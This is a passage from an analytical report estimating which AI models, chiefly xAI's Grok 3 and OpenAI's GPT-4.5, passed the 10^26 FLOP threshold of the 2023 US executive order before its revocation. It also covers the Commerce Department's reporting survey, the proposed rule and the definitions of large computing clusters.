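| 40,000 for 165 days | 1.7 x 10^26 | 2.3 x 10^26 |
| 100,000 for 90 days | 2.3 x 10^26 | 3.1 x 10^26 |
| 100,000 for 165 days | 4.2 x 10^26 | 5.6 x 10^26 |

The total falls below the threshold only with the smallest cluster, the shortest running time and low utilisation. Epoch AI intended its low figures for cluster size and training time as 10th percentiles, so each true value has a one-in-ten chance of being lower, and the chance that both are lower is smaller still. If the three inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, and utilisation has an 80 per cent chance of being between 30 and 50 per cent, the median total is about 2.6 x 10^26 FLOP, with roughly a one-in-forty chance that the total is below 10^26. The bigger uncertainty is whether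 Epoch AI has the right cluster and dates, which this calculation assumes.

The two Epoch AI pages disagree because they are based on different evidence. The estimate of 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP comes from benchmark imputation, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the threshold if that estimate were too low by a factor of only 1.6.

Imputation tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, so one could argue that GPT-4.5's true compute was even lower than 6.4 x 10^25. Epoch AI left Gemini 2.0 Pro without an imputed figure because of this tendency, and Google released that model in the same month as GPT-4.5.

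This objection is reasonable, but it assumes that GPT-4.5 used its compute about as well as other models of its time, which may not be true. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a model OpenAI would have called GPT-5. If so, the lesser name suggests that the results disappointed OpenAI. Imputation would underestimate a disappointing model's compute, because a large training run that went badly can produce similar results to a small one.

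The hardware evidence is stronger than the test scores. Apart from utilisation, the number of chips and the length of training determine the number of operations, while test scores also depend on data, training methods and luck. Epoch AI seems to agree, since it based its spending analysis on the cluster and training duration because it had more evidence about them than about FLOP. Even the list with the low figure describes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of similar scale, in an entry about a different model.

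Epoch AI's later statements also fit the higher range. In September 2025 it expected that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, whose cost it put at about $500 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost only about $140 million. Epoch AI probably estimated the cost from the same cluster, so this isn't independent confirmation. A July 2026 summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which gives a rough upper limit.

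Grok 3's place as the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data doesn't count against GPT-4.5, which came out ten days later.

### How good is the evidence about OpenAI's cluster?

Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch based its chip count on satellite images and on an estimate by another organisation, which it doesn't name.

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* on 4 September that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs that year. A month later, Dylan Patel named two that already existed, OpenAI's in Arizona and xAI's in Memphis (Windows Central, *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*). Epoch AI's unnamed source may well be SemiAnalysis too, so these shouldn't count as several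 independent estimates.

Both remarks date from about the time OpenAI reportedly finished the run, and a site with 100,000 chips in October could have had far fewer in May, when the run probably began. Goodyear reportedly has three buildings with about 100,000 H100s in total. If only one building was ready, OpenAI would have had around 32,000 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation would have performed almost exactly 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and about 1.3 x 10^26 in four months.

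There is some evidence that the new machine was already large in May. *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of technical notes, reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described a much larger, newly deployed system at a company conference that month. He compared it to a whale but didn't give a chip count.

OpenAI's prices also suggest that GPT-4.5 is a big model. It launched at $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. Prices also depend on profit margins and demand, so GPT-4.5 wasn't necessarily thirty times larger. But if it had even ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4o and was trained on the same amount of data, it would have used about 3.8 x 10^26 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. At that size, it would have stayed under the threshold only if it was trained on about a quarter as much data as GPT-4o, or less.

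OpenAI mentioned work on low-precision training when it presented GPT-4.5. If it did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, where an H100 is twice as fast, every total in the table above could be too low.

In 2024 an OpenAI executive suggested that the next model might be up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4. This widely repeated claim doesn't help here, because it can't have referred to the number of operations in this run. A hundred times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 x 10^27 FLOP, and 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days could do only 1.4 x 10^27.

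### When did OpenAI train GPT-4.5?

OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", but didn't name the model. Epoch AI takes it to be GPT-4.5, which fits later information about a project called Orion.

In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing Orion's training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in February 2025 that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5. OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024) reproduces the passage about the happy hour, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI will reportedly unleash next-gen Orion AI model this December* repeats the story, but both accounts come from one anonymous source. The Verge also pointed to a post in which Altman looked forward to the rising of the winter constellations, which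 include Orion.

OpenAI's announcement supports the May start, if it was about the same model, and a press report supports the September finish. "Finishing training" may have meant only pretraining, but that makes little difference here because GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model and post-training was probably a small part of its total training compute.

The Verge also reported that OpenAI had used o1 to generate synthetic data for Orion. The totals above don't include the compute for this step, and including it could only raise them.

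### When did each run pass 10^26?

These dates are when each run would have passed 10^26 FLOP under different assumptions. The GPT-4.5 dates are calculated from a training start of 28 May 2024, the latest consistent with OpenAI's announcement.

| Model | Start | Chips | Utilisation | Date it passed 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2024 | 100,000 | 40% | 26 June 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2024 | 40,000 | 40% | 9 August 2024 |
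| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2024 | 40,000 | 30% | 2 September 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 22 July 2024 | 100,000 | 40% | 20 August 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 21 September 2024 | 100,000 | 40% | 20 October 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 21 September 2024 | 30,000 | 40% | 27 December 2024 |

Every date is before the revocation on 20 January 2025. The last row is deliberately pessimistic, assuming the latest possible start and less than a third of the cluster. GPT-4.5 probably crossed the threshold before Grok 3, although Grok 3 was released earlier.

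Grok 3 was released 28 days after the order was revoked, and GPT-4.5 was released 38 days after. Anyone who dates the crossings by release would conclude that no model passed the threshold while the order was in force. Outside trackers have little choice but to use release dates, since they learn about most models only at launch. When Epoch AI reported in October 2024 that no model in its data had reached 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI had probably passed that total months earlier. BIS's September 2024 claim that the threshold exceeded virtually all models "in use" may still have been true, because GPT-4.5 existed but nobody outside OpenAI was using it.

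xAI was still training Grok 3 on 19 February 2025, so some of its reinforcement learning happened after the order had gone. Pretraining alone was enough to cross the threshold, and xAI had finished that about two weeks before the revocation.

### What would overturn this?

The case that GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold in time would be weakened most by finding that the run OpenAI began in May 2024 produced another model, or that OpenAI abandoned that run and started again. A restarted run could still have crossed in time if it began by about 22 December 2024, assuming 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. But the May and September dates would no longer be evidence that it did.

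The other weak point is the number of chips. To reach 10^26 FLOP between 28 May and the end of September, OpenAI needed an average of about 23,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, or 31,000 at 30 per cent. If construction records or dated satellite images showed that Goodyear had fewer than that in the summer of 2024, a crossing would be unlikely unless OpenAI was also using chips elsewhere. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the model's number of active parameters and training tokens.

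The conclusion about Grok 3 is harder to overturn. It would be wrong only if xAI used less than a third of Colossus on average and its statements about Grok 2 were also wrong or misleading. The date is a little less certain than the crossing itself, because it depends on Musk's posts and xAI's account of when pretraining ended. If the run was slower than xAI implied and continued past 20 January, Grok 3 could have crossed the threshold just after the order ended.

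## Which other developers may have crossed by early 2025, and which had not?

Google and Anthropic are the only other developers that could realistically have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of March 2025. Google may have done so with Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic with a model it never released. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the leading Chinese and European developers almost certainly had not passed the threshold by then.

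Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The list has 33 entries, including a few from after March 2025. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, have estimates above 10^26. Eight entries, all Google or OpenAI models, have no compute figure.

### Google

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, is the largest Google model with a published compute estimate. Epoch AI estimated 5.0 x 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and hardware details. The model's paper, *Gemini* (2023), mentions "a large fleet" of TPUv4s, Google's own AI chips, in several data centres. Outside reports put the fleet at about 57,000 to 77,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 275 trillion operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the fleet would have needed four and a half to six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.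 Google also kept some chips in each group of 4,096 as spares, which would lengthen the run. A run that long is possible, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably under the threshold.

Gemini 1.5 Pro probably did not cross the threshold. Its training compute is imputed at 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP, and that figure would have to be too low by a factor of about six for the model to have crossed. In Epoch AI's tests of the imputation method, errors that large fell outside the 90 per cent interval.

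Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It says only that training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because the model did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, has argued from Google's hardware that Gemini 2.0 used 6 to 9 x 10^26. His argument runs as follows:

1. In December 2024, as it released the first Gemini 2.0 model, Google also made clusters of 100,000 TPUv6e chips generally available to cloud customers. It therefore probably had several of them.
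2. A TPUv6e is about as fast as an H100, so one cluster can do about 3 x 10^26 operations in three months at 40 per cent utilisation.
3. Google can train a single model across several data centres, as it did with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.
4. Two or three clusters would give 6 to 9 x 10^26. That is roughly ten times Nesov's own estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described a tenfold increase per generation as a good target.

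The arithmetic is fine, but it shows only what Google could have done. Google also needed chips for research, cloud customers and running its products.

Nesov's estimate is based on TPUv6e clusters, but according to Google's later paper, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 family was the first that Google trained on the TPUv5p, which is about half as fast. This makes the TPUv6e clusters a poor basis for the estimate. It doesn't refute the estimate, because the paper covers 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but not 2.0 Pro, and Google may have used both kinds of chip. The dates also give the estimate little support. Gemini 2.0's training data ended in June 2024, six months before the TPUv6e clusters became generally available, though Google could have used them earlier.

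Gemini 2.0 Pro's performance is ambiguous evidence of how much compute Google used to train it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Gemini 2.5 is the new SOTA* assumes that Google had 100,000 TPUv6e chips for training, considers the model weak compared with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and wonders whether Google wrote it off as a failed run. It's at least as likely that Google used less compute than the commenter assumes.

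Still, a crossing by Gemini 2.0 Pro can't be ruled out. Even if Nesov's figure is six times too high, the model would reach the threshold. One cluster of 100,000 TPUv6e chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

The same goes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025. It was probably a new pretraining run, since its data extends to January 2025. *Gemini 2.5* describes training on "multiple" pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, spread over several data centres, but doesn't give the number of pods. At 40 per cent utilisation, one pod would take about 700 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so seven pods would take 100 days and three would take almost eight months. Google reports that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, which suggests a very large number of chips. If Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold, its recent data suggests it may well have done so after the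 revocation on 20 January.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's released models were under the threshold. Epoch AI estimates by imputation that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 x 10^25. The cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggests a total below 10^26. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the model had cost "a few $10M's". At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $30 million buys 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP and $90 million buys 6.4 x 10^25. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold only by spending near the top of that range and doing most of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format.

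Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 1.1 x 10^25 to 1.0 x 10^26 FLOP, so only the top of the range reaches the threshold. Anthropic has denied that the model crossed it. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI for a general audience, had described Claude 3.7 in *A new generation of AIs* (One Useful Thing) as part of a new generation trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He corrected the article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". The denial is second-hand and doesn't specify what Anthropic counted. But it is consistent with the model's training cost, and Anthropic had no reporting duty to avoid because the 2023 order had been revoked a month earlier.

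Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic promised but never released, is harder to judge. Anthropic removed it from its website. In November 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison quotes, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision, and Amodei said that Anthropic still planned to release the model but wouldn't commit to a date.

A month later, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well. They said Anthropic kept it in-house because it was expensive to run, and used it to write training data and judge answers for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats this claim but adds no independent evidence.

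In January 2025, Amodei contradicted part of the story by denying that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a rejection of the claim about Opus. But the two accounts may be about different versions of Sonnet. Patel and colleagues described the updated version of October 2024, while Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his essay, which fits the original version.

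Amodei denied that Anthropic had used a larger model to train Sonnet, but not that a larger model existed. In the same essay, he wrote that AI companies sometimes use their extra chips for larger models that are unfinished or took several attempts.

Anthropic probably trained a model bigger than Sonnet in 2024, but no reliable figure for its compute is public. One indirect clue is Anthropic's statement in December 2024 that a new Amazon cluster would have more than five times the computing power it had used to train its current leading models. Patel and colleagues estimate that cluster at 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which have about the same combined peak speed as 250,000 H100s. A fifth of that is 50,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation. We therefore can't rule out that Claude 3.5 Opus crossed the threshold, but Anthropic didn't say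 which models it meant or how long it had trained them.

### OpenAI's other models

GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's only released model above the threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8 x 10^25. Both estimates are imputed, but Epoch AI also gives an 80 per cent range for GPT-4o, from 1 x 10^25 to 5 x 10^25. If the uncertainty is log-normal, that range implies about a 1 per cent chance that GPT-4o crossed the threshold.

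Some outsiders think the chance is higher. A single building at the Goodyear site could have done 10^26 operations in three months for about $140 million, which isn't an unreasonable price for a flagship model. However, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, around the time it seems to have started using the site. GPT-4o's low price also suggests a fairly small model, which would have needed a lot of data to reach the threshold. With 200 billion active parameters, for example, it would have needed 83 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

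Epoch AI has no compute figures for the reasoning models o1 and o3, but in its analysis of OpenAI's spending it assumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Even if GPT-4o's training compute was at the top of its estimated range and post-training added another 30 per cent, the most that Epoch AI allows, the total would be 6.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

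OpenAI had only previewed o3 by March 2025, and the preview was very probably under the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For o3 to cross it from a base of 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, its reinforcement learning would have had to use about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4o's entire training. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending on this stage was still "small for all players". One Useful Thing suggests that o3 "seems to be" a model of the 10^26 class, citing its excellent performance, but this is weak evidence because a reasoning model's scores are a poor guide to its training compute.

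OpenAI's video generator, Sora, is a more remote possibility. The top of Epoch AI's 80 per cent range for Sora Turbo is 10^26 FLOP, which implies about a one-in-ten chance that it crossed the threshold. Google's Veo 2 has no compute figure. Epoch AI places both companies' video models above 10^25 because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly below that. This comparison provides little evidence about whether they exceeded 10^26.

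### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Meta publishes more about its models than its main US rivals do, so its position is clearer. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025 while it was still training, has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta used about 30 trillion tokens of training data for the Llama 4 family. With these figures, the 6ND formula gives 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's preliminary estimate. Meta would have had to train Behemoth on nearly twice as much data to reach the threshold.

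Having enough chips does not prove that a developer crossed the threshold. Epoch AI singles out Meta as one of the companies with enough chips for large-scale training, yet Meta's largest known run used only about half the threshold amount of compute.

Microsoft is on the same list of well-equipped companies, but Epoch AI reviewed its recent releases exhaustively and found no model above even 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI checked Amazon only briefly and also found nothing above 10^25. Nvidia's largest entry is Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 x 10^25. Inflection AI, a smaller US developer, reported 1.0 x 10^25 for Inflection-2. To cross the threshold, any of these companies would have needed at least five times the training compute of its largest known model.

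### Chinese and European developers

The largest estimate for a Chinese model is 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. The estimate is imputed and therefore rough, but Z.ai's spending makes a crossing implausible. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the accounts Z.ai disclosed when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange to work out that it spent $216 million on research and training compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, the middle of the range they assume for pretraining on Chinese developers' chips. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent $141 million on such compute in a comparable year.

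ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has far more money. Epoch AI estimates that training ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is firmer than the one for GLM-4-Plus because Epoch calculated it from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

DeepSeek attracted the most attention in early 2025, but training DeepSeek-V3 took far less computation than the threshold. Amodei accepts the company's figure of about $6 million for the training run, which at $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation buys about 4 x 10^24 operations. He also cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If all of them had been as fast as an H100, DeepSeek could have reached the threshold in about two months, but some were slower, and there is no sign that it tried. Amodei runs a competitor, Anthropic, and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had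 no obvious reason to understate DeepSeek's chip count.

In Europe, the French company Mistral reached an estimated 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large 2.

The reporting duty applied to US companies, so a developer in China or France that crossed the threshold would not have had to report to BIS. The planned rule for US cloud providers might have covered the training run if the developer had rented American chips, but it never took effect.

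### Runs that developers kept private

All of these judgments depend on what developers have disclosed or accidentally revealed. Epoch AI argues that the largest models at any given time are likely to be known. This is reasonable because a company that has spent $100 million or more on a model usually wants to sell it, though Claude 3.5 Opus may be an exception.

OpenAI had enough money for other exceptions. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only about 10 per cent of the $5 billion it spent on research and training compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. At $140 million each, the remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

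The real number must be far smaller, because developers needed enough chips as well as money. A run of that size ties up tens of thousands of connected chips for a month or more, and few companies had such a cluster in 2024. OpenAI's known cluster, at Goodyear, was probably busy with GPT-4.5 until September. In the nearly four months between then and the revocation, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could have completed three more runs just over the threshold. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made any.

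Abandoned runs are even harder to detect, because they never become products. Epoch AI finds candidates partly by looking for high test scores, so its search would also tend to miss a large but disappointing model from a lesser-known developer.

A developer may also train a large model only to teach smaller ones. *Gemini 2.5* describes using a larger "teacher" model to train the smaller models in the series. The teacher may have been Gemini 2.5 Pro or a model Google never released.

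### How many had crossed?

The estimates and confidence labels in this table are from Epoch AI unless marked otherwise. Anthropic has two rows because its largest model may be one it didn't release.

| Developer | Largest estimated model by March 2025 | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 4.6 x 10^26 | High-precision | Probably over |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 x 10^25 imputed; about 2.6 x 10^26 calculated from hardware | Low-precision (imputed figure) | Probably over |
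| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro | None | Speculative | Cannot be ruled out |
| Anthropic (unreleased) | Claude 3.5 Opus | None | Not listed | Cannot be ruled out |
| Anthropic (released) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Under |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training | 5.2 x 10^25 | High-precision, preliminary | Under |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 x 10^25 | High-precision | Under |
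| Microsoft | None above 10^25 | Below 10^25 | Exhaustive review | Under |
| Amazon | None above 10^25 | Probably below 10^25 | Brief review | Under |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Under |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 x 10^25 | High-precision | Under |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | About 4 x 10^24, calculated from cost | Not listed | Under |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 x 10^25 | Low-precision | Under |

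The low count is one run, xAI's Grok 3. The central count adds OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for two runs by two developers. The high count also adds Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, for five runs by four developers. The high count excludes the video models, which are unlikely to have crossed the threshold, and any run unknown outside its developer.

The central count includes only models that probably crossed the threshold, based on public evidence, so it may well be lower than the true total. If each of the three uncertain models had an independent one-in-three chance of having crossed, the chance that at least one did would be about 70 per cent.

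## What had to be reported before any model crossed?

Companies had to report to the government well before any of them had a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company had to report once it set out to build such a model, and anyone had to report once they began assembling a computing cluster large enough to train one quickly. Models trained mainly on biological data had a threshold a thousand times lower, which at least one American model passed while the order was in force. The order therefore covered more than the two crossings in the central count for early 2025.

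### A duty that began with a plan

In the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, section 4.2(a) covers companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
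- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, and any safety measures the company had taken.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had until July 2024 to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2(a) didn't require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none could apparently comply by saying so.

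The reporting requirements are best read as applying once a company planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. BIS read them this way in both its survey and its proposed rule. The interim threshold in Section 4.2(b) doesn't quite fit this reading, because it covered any model that "was trained" using more than that amount. Taken literally, it would let a company wait to report until training had passed the threshold, and the words about intent and planned training would have almost no effect.

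### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register notice of the proposed rule, the survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS chose the recipients, so a company could receive the survey without having trained a model above the threshold.

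Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the survey the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said it would require companies to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with safety data. Her description had no compute threshold, which made it much broader than the order, but she may have been speaking loosely. The news report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* named OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies the requirement would affect. In November 2023, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Both lists were journalists' expectations. BIS has not published a list of recipients, and it isn't clear whether xAI, then less than a year old, was one of them.

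Officials said very little about the companies' replies. On 29 January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said only that companies now had to report. Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) said that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters for such training. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* repeats that sentence almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

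That sentence shows that companies reported plans, which a count of finished models would miss. No released model was above the threshold in October 2024, so the red-team results must have come from smaller or unreleased models. GPT-4.5 is a possible source, since OpenAI had reportedly finished training it a month earlier, but the results could equally have come from smaller models such as GPT-4o.

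The names of the companies and models, the compute figures and the test results stayed confidential. BIS collected the information under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President gather information about the industries that supply national defence. Section 705 of the act bars the government from disclosing such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Even if OpenAI and xAI reported their largest runs in full, outsiders would still have to estimate how much compute those runs used.

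It is also uncertain how well BIS kept up with new plans. The survey went out four months before OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model. The order required ongoing reporting, but BIS had published no schedule for updates. BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey" in its September press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). A company that answered fully in February might not have reported a run it planned in the summer unless BIS asked again.

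### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS released a proposed rule on 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within the next six months.

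The process had several steps:

1. The company emails BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, listing the relevant activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS replies with questions on training plans, security, model weights and red-team results. It can also ask about other safety matters and national security risks.
3. The company answers within 30 days. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a fuller version, and it has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
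4. A company that later has nothing to report must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop writing.

If the rule had applied throughout 2024, the six-month window in the notifications due on 15 April would have covered the start of training for both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, provided that each company had already planned its run. BIS would then have known about both runs more than two months before the earliest plausible date for either to pass 10^26 FLOP.

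BIS expected the rule to affect few companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This range is surprisingly vague given that BIS had spent months collecting survey replies. Perhaps nobody had settled how to measure a cluster near the threshold, or BIS didn't want to reveal anything about the replies. A company could be counted for its cluster alone, so an estimate of up to 15 companies doesn't mean that as many had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

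BIS estimated that reporting would take the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centres.

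Some critics objected to the requirement's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress had meant the act for securing munitions in wartime, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Raimondo answered that modern defence also depends on AI, semiconductors and data centres. The foundation, which opposed the requirement, argued that the act exists to increase production when supplies run short, and that there was no shortage of AI.

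In its notice, BIS answered part of this objection by citing a passage of the act that lets the government collect information for studies of the defence industry's capabilities. It also argued that military suppliers would need safe and secure AI models. The passage doesn't mention a shortage, so it gives BIS a fairly good argument for a survey. It is less clear whether an open-ended series of quarterly reports on safety tests still counts as a study of industrial capacity.

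BIS never finalized the rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Even a quick final rule could probably have produced only one round of notifications, on 15 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports, but not BIS's general power to survey industry, which came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order.

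### The cluster threshold

The order also required reports on hardware, whether or not anyone had used it to train a large model. Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power. Because "develop" comes before "possess", an owner probably had to report a cluster while it was still under construction.

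Until Commerce set other conditions, a cluster qualified if it met three tests:

- Its machines were physically together in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them all, directly or through one another.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

The last test is a speed, not a total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s shows how much depends on the way one measures it. At 16-bit precision, each chip can do about 9.9 x 10^14 operations a second:

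100,000 x (9.9 x 10^14) = 9.9 x 10^19 operations a second

That is 1 per cent below the threshold, and about 1,000 more chips would reach it. At 8-bit precision the same chips are twice as fast, giving about 2 x 10^20, double the threshold, so roughly 50,500 H100s would be enough.

The order didn't specify which precision to use. The 8-bit figure seems the better reading, because the order refers to a theoretical maximum, counts both integer and floating-point operations, and makes no adjustment for precision. Developers can also do much of their training in 8-bit. But an owner with 100,000 chips who preferred not to report could have made a reasonable case for the 16-bit figure.

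Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, which doubles the rating again by counting on the chip to skip some of the multiplications by zero. At the sparse 8-bit speed, about 25,000 H100s would reach 10^20. In the proposed rule, BIS excluded sparse speeds by measuring capacity "without sparsity", but it still didn't specify a precision.

BIS also proposed raising the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The second change matters more for the largest developers. Under the order, a company could have split its chips between two sites, each below 10^20, and trained one model across both without either site qualifying. BIS's wording might have covered that arrangement if the link between the sites was fast enough.

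A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, with a peak of 10^20 operations a second, performs 4 x 10^19 at 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, it reaches the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If the cluster reaches its peak only at 8-bit precision and the developer trains in 16-bit, the same run takes about 58 days.

BIS could infer from a report on a qualifying cluster that its owner could cross the model threshold within a month or two. A smaller cluster could also cross it, given more time. For example, 25,000 H100s would take nearly four months, but they have only half the speed at which a cluster had to be reported, even at 8-bit precision. BIS would have learned about such a run only from the developer's report on its training plans.

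### Which clusters qualified by January 2025?

xAI's Colossus has the best claim. Its first 100,000 H100s put it above the threshold at 8-bit precision and just below it at 16-bit. If xAI began its 92-day expansion to 200,000 chips when Colossus launched in September 2024, it finished in December. The exact date hardly matters for the threshold, because xAI needed only about 1 per cent more chips to pass it at 16-bit as well.

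The other candidates are less certain. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. At Microsoft's Goodyear site, a single building is too small to qualify even at 8-bit precision, so the site qualifies only if its buildings count as one data centre. Microsoft, as the owner, would presumably have reported the cluster, while OpenAI reported its training plans.

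In this table, the speeds are calculated from the chip counts, treating all of Colossus's chips as H100s.

| Cluster | Chips | Peak at 16-bit (per second) | Peak at 8-bit (per second) | Above 10^20 by January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
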